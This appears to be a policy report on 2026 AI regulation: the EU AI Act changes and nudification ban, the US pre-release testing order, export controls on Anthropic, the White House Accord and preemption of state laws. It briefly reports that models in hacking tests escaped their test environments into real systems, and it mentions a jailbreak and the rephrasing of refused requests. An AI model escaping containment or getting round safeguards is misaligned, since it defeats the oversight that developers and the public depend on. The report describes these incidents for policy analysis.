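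Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the bill, said victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the ban stopped the abuse "at source". TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* reports that up to 95 per cent of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography and that 99 per cent of deepfake pornography targets women, but does not name the research behind these figures. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes is a poor remedy for such images, since labelling an image as artificial does not undo the humiliation of the person in it.

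A provider breaks the new rules if it sells a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if a system's design or abilities make the banned material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification by the user, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result and correct misuse. This second test matters for general-purpose image and video tools, which are not illegal merely because they can produce a nude image.

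Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including removing harmful images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. William Fry infers that a provider could hardly rely on its terms of use alone, which seems right because those terms do not stop a user from making the request.

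The test is less certain for models that people can download, because the provider cannot monitor how they use them. Under Recital 12, the method of release affects which corrections are reasonable. Providers must also anticipate users who get around safeguards without significant technical modification. It is unclear whether a short round of fine-tuning that removes a downloadable model's safeguards counts as significant. The first person to do this needs some skill, but others can then download the altered model and use it without any.

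Deployers break the law only if they use a system in order to make the banned material. Producing it by accident is not a breach, and neither is lawfully using a tool with poor safeguards. William Fry points out that the AI Act does not apply to private individuals using AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law remains the main way to deal with cases like a teenager making such an image of a classmate.

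The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or images in which nobody is identifiable. Increasing what an existing intimate picture exposes counts as manipulation, but adjusting its brightness does not. A system made to produce intimate images of consenting adults is lawful, but its provider must have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. For child sexual abuse material, the exceptions depend on national law and can cover police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

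### An image generator launched in June 2026

Suppose a company released a general-purpose image generator in June 2026. Both of the deadlines on 2 December applied to it.

The first concerned marking. Because the generator was on the market before 2 August, the company had four extra months to make its images detectable by software as artificial. The Commission had proposed six months and Parliament three. If the company had launched on 3 August, it would have had to mark images from the first day. It does not have to go back and mark images made before 2 August. It can show compliance by following the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, published in June 2026, or by another adequate method. If it uses another method, it can expect more questions from regulators.

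The second deadline was for the new bans, and launching in June did not exempt the company from them. Suppose users can upload a colleague's photograph and repeatedly get a realistic nude by rephrasing a refused request. The result is reproducible and needs no technical modification, so the company's legal position depends on its safeguards. If it only forbids such requests in its terms of use, it is probably breaking the law and risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. If it filters uploads and outputs with current methods, tests the filters and closes loopholes as users find them, it can probably keep the system on the market even though an occasional image gets through. It needs records of those tests as evidence.

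### The first steps against nudification apps

On the day the bans began to apply, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how they assess the risk of spreading nudification apps and what they do to prevent it. The Commission made the requests under the Digital Services Act because an app store that only distributes such an app is not its provider under the AI Act. These companies are a sensible place to start, since a small developer can relaunch an app under a new name, but most users still find it through the same few stores and search engines.

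National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the bans. People can complain to the responsible authority (through an online form for systems the AI Office oversees) or go directly to court. The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, providers have to judge their safeguards mainly by the recitals and the draft.

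### Whether the law only buys time

The regulation left the duties on frontier models unchanged and strengthened the AI Office's powers to inspect the largest developers and fine them over their chatbots. Those companies do gain from the later high-risk dates, but so does every small maker of hiring software. The regulation therefore fits poorly with some critics' view of the May deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech, reported in Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026).

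The complaint that the law merely postpones the problem is stronger, because a later deadline does not by itself produce standards or trained inspectors. The Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published a draft for consultation on 19 May, after negotiators had agreed on the delay, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* recounts. The IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* says this lateness played a key role in getting the omnibus passed quickly. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, and the law gave them 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I products.

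The regulation sets new deadlines for the Commission, some of which leave companies little time to prepare. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. If that guidance or the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose, as they did in 2026, between enforcing duties that companies do not know how to meet and granting another delay. The first delay has also given companies a reason to wait for another.

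Still, the extra time is valuable if the standards bodies use it. At the end of 2025 they aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Meeting that target would give providers of Annex III systems about a year to apply the standards, compared with no time under the original dates. The law also addresses some of the causes of the delay by making testing bodies easier to approve and defining a safety component more clearly, though it does little to make the standards arrive sooner.

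The other main objection is that people will go without protection for longer. The legislators answer in recital 40 that missing standards and authorities would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. After the June vote, the European Parliament reported that Arba Kokalari, the Swedish member who led the work with McNamara, had told Parliament they were "pressing the pause button". McNamara stressed legal certainty and said the Act's structure was intact. The legislators' case is good for duties such as accuracy and bias testing. Without standards or working authorities, those duties would have been expensive to follow and difficult to enforce, so they might have protected few people in their first year. The new bans also protect people from a serious harm that the 2024 Act did not specifically prohibit.

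That reasoning does not apply to duties that need no technical standard, such as telling workers about high-risk systems, which both the proposal and the final law postpone. It also does not justify an exemption with no end date. The legislators could have given older systems a few more years and then required them all to comply, as they did for systems intended for public authorities. Someone whose job application goes through an old private system may never have the AI Act's protection, while someone whose benefits claim goes through an equally old government system will have it by August 2030.

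## April to October 2026: the US turns to voluntary pre-release testing

In spring 2026, while EU negotiators were agreeing to give companies more time, the Trump administration wanted a way to examine the most capable models before release. It had spent its first year removing rules for AI developers and still did not want to impose new ones, so Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which then switched off its two strongest models for every customer. Critics have since argued that the scheme is not really voluntary.

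### Mythos and the cancelled signing

The administration changed course largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic previewed in April that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. By early June it had found thousands of flaws, according to Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a model greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack, but defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws first. Anthropic therefore gave it only to partners it had chosen itself, so they could strengthen their systems before the technology spread (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

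In May the government expanded the voluntary testing that CAISI had inherited from Biden's AI Safety Institute. Several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024.

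Trump planned to sign an executive order on pre-release testing on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the signing because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday. The draft had asked developers to give the government access to their models up to 90 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes lobbying against the draft by the industry and by David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI. The version Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, cut the period to at most 30 days. Sacks called this "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

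### Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. They must consult NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, but the order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

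The agencies use the test to set a threshold for cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The threshold is classified, so developers have to ask whether a model is covered. Under Biden's order they could work this out themselves, because the compute threshold was public. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it also had advanced cyber capabilities.

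Sacks said the order was meant only for models that represent a step change in cyber capability, such as Mythos, not for each new version of an existing model. The order contains no such limit, so the number of covered models depends on where the agencies set the threshold.

Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
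- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027, the government could have access from 30 January. The order sets no date or waiting period for any public release that follows.

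The order does not specify which officials may use a model during those 30 days. It requires protection for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against misuse by insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. It gives no criteria for trusted partners beyond the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. A separate section directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, more accessible to state and local authorities and to organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks.

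The same section created a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It was due within 30 days, and the White House launched it in mid-July.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers they already have under other laws, so an agency with another legal basis for restricting a model could still do so.

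The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Those centres don't depend on money from developers and already handle classified work. Adding an assessor would take time out of a short 30-day window, but the centres could check the test itself before a developer submits a model.

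### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

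The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, a company that CNN identified as Amazon had reported a jailbreak that it said gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing a model for such a reason would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

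Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that he named CAISI when asked who carried out such evaluations. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders can't judge whether the government or Anthropic was right. Kessler's answer may make CAISI's voluntary work harder. Developers have been willing to show CAISI their models partly because it could not punish them, and they may be more guarded if its findings can lead to a shutdown.

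On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone, and did so about two weeks later. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on security protocols for future releases, and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement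 to CNBC in July, reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details.

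Smaller developers complained about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A company that was not at the meeting but later builds a covered model would have to prepare for a process it has never seen. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

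The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry the NSA. These risks do not justify hiding the whole framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, with classified methods of assessment. The government could likewise publish a rough measure of capability that triggers a review, the deadlines and the possible outcomes, while keeping the detailed tests classified.

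### Models that left their test environments

Over the summer, developers disclosed that models had entered outside computer systems without permission during tests of their hacking ability. These tests give a model targets in an environment that is supposed to be closed, but in several cases the models reached the internet and, from there, real systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four such cases at Anthropic and mentions incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

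The June order was poorly suited to this problem. It provides for government access to a nearly finished model shortly before release, but an accident of this kind can happen months earlier, during the developer's own tests. The order also has no provision for companies to report such accidents. Members of Congress introduced bills to impose mandatory duties, but the White House chose a second voluntary measure.

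### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. The company signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to give the government access to its models, did not sign.

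The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to adopt four layers of control. It originally set no deadlines, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories and the administration agreed on target dates on 3 December.

| Layer | What the company undertakes | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
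| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of this is legally binding. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Auditors check only whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text in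 The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the six companies gave up nothing, since they already had all four layers. This may be too dismissive, because in 2025 Stelling and colleagues found few firm public commitments on governance in developers' safety frameworks, and a named auditor with a hiring deadline would be a change for some developers. The article also objects that if these steps became law, which the Accord says may make sense over time, the signatories would have written rules they already followed. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights would have to pay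 to catch up. That is a real danger, but legislators could avoid much of it with a revenue threshold like California's.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A voluntary accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, so the risk of lawsuits could limit what they agree on.

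On 4 October Trump announced an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

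### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Critics on the left and right say that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had really created an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case, arguing that the administration decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October list of open questions.

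The law mostly contradicts this view. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule and can release its model without permission. Just Security, a site on national security law, argues that the president could not have used this order to create a mandatory permit system anyway, because it invokes no statute that would support one, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. A company that declines seems at first to lose only advance notice of whether its model is covered and a say in who gets early access to it.

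The larger risk is a letter like the one Anthropic received. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler came close to an open threat, answering that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. The June letter restricted only foreigners, but a developer with customers and staff around the world can't easily exclude them, so a licence requirement can work as a ban. Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19 days and, by the company's own account, affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

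The legal basis for such letters is weak, however. The government has regularly sent chip companies private letters requiring licences for particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several difficulties:

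- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.
- Congress is considering a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.
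- One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

An Anthropic customer that has employees in Canada has asked a court to strike down the order. Commerce has since lifted the controls, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. Even a developer with a strong case might have to keep its product off the market while waiting for a ruling. The threat of such controls can therefore put pressure on developers even if their legal basis is uncertain, much like the administration's threat to withhold grants from states with AI laws.

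Anthropic's experience also shows how the system differs from licensing. The company had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it still received the letter. A licence normally sets out what its holder may do and on what conditions, and an applicant who is refused one can usually appeal, but the developers have no such assurance. Kessler confirmed that the June letter, unlike a licence application, had not needed review by other departments. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no proof of this, but the secrecy makes it hard to rule out.

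"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. The government disrupts releases case by case, using a power of uncertain legality. Conner worries that a president could use this power to favour one company over a competitor, or to give one political party a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

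Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and judicial review. Kessler was right to tell the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, but his bureau had just imposed a stricter measure than anything in Biden's order, without a public rule. In June 2026 even the European Commission, which has a statute for frontier models, did not yet have the power to order a model off the market.

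### Where federal power binds

Federal consumer protection law binds AI developers more clearly, because the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices covers them without any new statute. On 30 September, the day after the Accord, the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, the investigation concerns what the companies disclosed and how they contained their models in connection with a series of incidents, and the FTC also planned to question METR, which had examined several of them. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

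Unlike pre-release tests, these demands are compulsory, because the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. The investigation could also give the Accord some indirect legal effect. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. But the commission mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and it has no general power to set safety standards for models or to review models before release. Ferguson, its chairman, has also dismissed the leading developers' campaign for safety rules as a strategy to keep out competitors, so he seems unlikely to use the investigation to develop such standards.

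A company that needs a licence to export chips commits an offence if it ships without one, and the government can refuse to grant it. The Trump administration abandoned Biden's worldwide AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 but kept controls aimed at China. Since 19 November 2026 companies have also needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been able to use such chips abroad without importing them. These rules limit who can train frontier models, but they don't require American developers to make their models safer.

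The controls also depend on enforcement. As of July 2026, the bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It was, though, asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. In the autumn, reports about Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, led members of both parties to seek stricter controls in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress was still considering them in early December.

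## 2026: agencies, courts and Congress dispute state AI laws

Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but almost a year later the agencies had not won a court ruling against any. The administration had more success outside court. A Republican bill in Utah failed after the White House objected to it, and Colorado replaced its law before a judge could rule on the Justice Department's challenge. In Congress, the leading House bill would displace state laws on frontier models, but one of its two main sponsors is rewriting it to keep stricter state laws in force.

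### The letter to Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, wrote Utah's HB 286 to regulate developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably access, they would also have needed a child protection plan.

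On 12 February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, so its influence presumably came from Utah Republicans' reluctance to defy a Republican president. The White House rejected the bill even though it included a child protection plan, which shows how little the December order's exemption for child safety laws covers.

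Opposing the White House did not obviously hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

### Colorado changes its law before a ruling

Trump had singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act in his order. The Act placed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that develop or use algorithms for decisions such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Colorado from enforcing the Act while the case continued. The Justice Department joined xAI's side later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate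 Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

The Justice Department objected that the Act restricted discriminatory algorithms but exempted those designed to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination". Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). This argument differs from the order's two main ones, which concerned interstate commerce and existing federal regulations. It would also be of little use against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which address catastrophic risk and have no comparable exemption.

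On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration got a weaker law in Colorado. But the original Act would now never take effect, so a judge had little reason to decide whether it was constitutional, and the administration got no precedent to use against other states.

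It is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed. Proskauer notes that efforts to amend and delay the Act were already under way when xAI sued, though a federal challenge gave legislators another reason to finish before 30 June. It was also unclear which state would be next. The Commerce Department's review of "onerous" state laws was due in March, but the department had not published it when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared.

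### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. The order had given the agency 90 days to publish a statement, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, so the proposal came almost four months late.

The proposal develops the order's theory that a company may deceive consumers if it alters a model's output to satisfy a state law. Its premise is that people generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions and recommendations. The FTC (2026) argues that a state law requiring such changes is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with the federal scheme. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the theory extends deception law beyond false claims about a product to how a company designs and tunes a model.

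The FTC accepts in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by being truthful about what its model aims to do. A company that does so can obey both federal and state law, which removes the conflict on which the commission bases its argument for preemption.

EPIC told the commission that the agency had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone, and that it had no authority to preempt state law in any case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make this worse (EFF, 2026). The December order had suggested using the First Amendment against state disclosure laws.

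The FTC also had concerns about Colorado's revised Act, which its proposed statement cites as an example of a law that might encourage companies to steer their output. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal, and neither the FTC's theory nor the Justice Department's lawsuit had led to a court ruling on a state AI law.

### The March framework and the June draft

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The technology lobby group CCIA welcomed it, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework's effect depended on whether Congress enacted it.

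On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build and train models. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their civil rights, labour and privacy laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarks. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

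In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and undergo audits twice a year. CAISI would have certified the auditors. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a partly regulatory role.

Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, said that tying states' hands was unacceptable even as part of a serious effort to regulate AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge other state laws in court. Their fear was reasonable because building a model and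 using it are hard to separate. For example, a rule against chatbots giving dangerous medical advice governs use, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply.

The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier rules went into a separate bill.

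### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The version on Trahan's website misprints the threshold as 10 × 26, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from her office gives the right figure. Duties increase with a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development, both over the past three years.

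| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; regular reports on risks from internal use; registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months |

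Because the bill counts spending, it would cover companies that California's law exempts from its main duties. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on its models would be a large developer under the bill, but it would fall far below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 does not do. The under secretary could later raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover them.

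The annual audit checks only whether a large developer has followed its own framework. For the very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives an outside body part of the decision about acceptable risk, which the EU's Code of Practice does not do. But the organization must weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass deaths, and the bill gives no method for doing so. Each organization would propose its own method when applying for a licence, and developers could look for the most lenient one.

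The under secretary could revoke an auditor's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But auditors would be largely immune from lawsuits, because an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some immunity, but such a high standard also removes much of their financial reason to be careful.

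Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which is not the case in California.

For most breaches, the US attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority.

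The bill also lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts up to 90 and can be renewed on new findings. The developer can demand a hearing where the secretary must justify the order, but courts generally cannot review it until it is final. A developer could therefore lose access to its own product for longer than Anthropic did in June (19 days) before any judge examined the reasons.

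Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the letter to Anthropic, because Commerce could have cited a lesser security risk and still relied on export law. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill still lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model.

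### The preemption clause

Under Section 9(b), no state may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, and incident reporting. Section 9(c) preserves states' power to:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers
- regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, so long as this places no substantive duties on developers over training, testing or release
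- protect minors from harm caused by AI
- set rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI

The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" could be read to mean that laws already in force can stay, but the ban covers enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests they cannot.

The clause covers a narrower subject than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia criticised the draft's three-year limit, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the bill, since its clause would not expire.

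Another problem is that preemption would begin on the day the bill became law, but the federal duties would start later. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, large developers would not need a federal framework until March 2028. The requirement to hire licensed auditors would start later still, because the under secretary must first write the rules and approve an auditor, and developers then have another year to hire one. One of the bill's supporters, in a statement carried by the press release site Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would close the gap without changing anything else in the bill.

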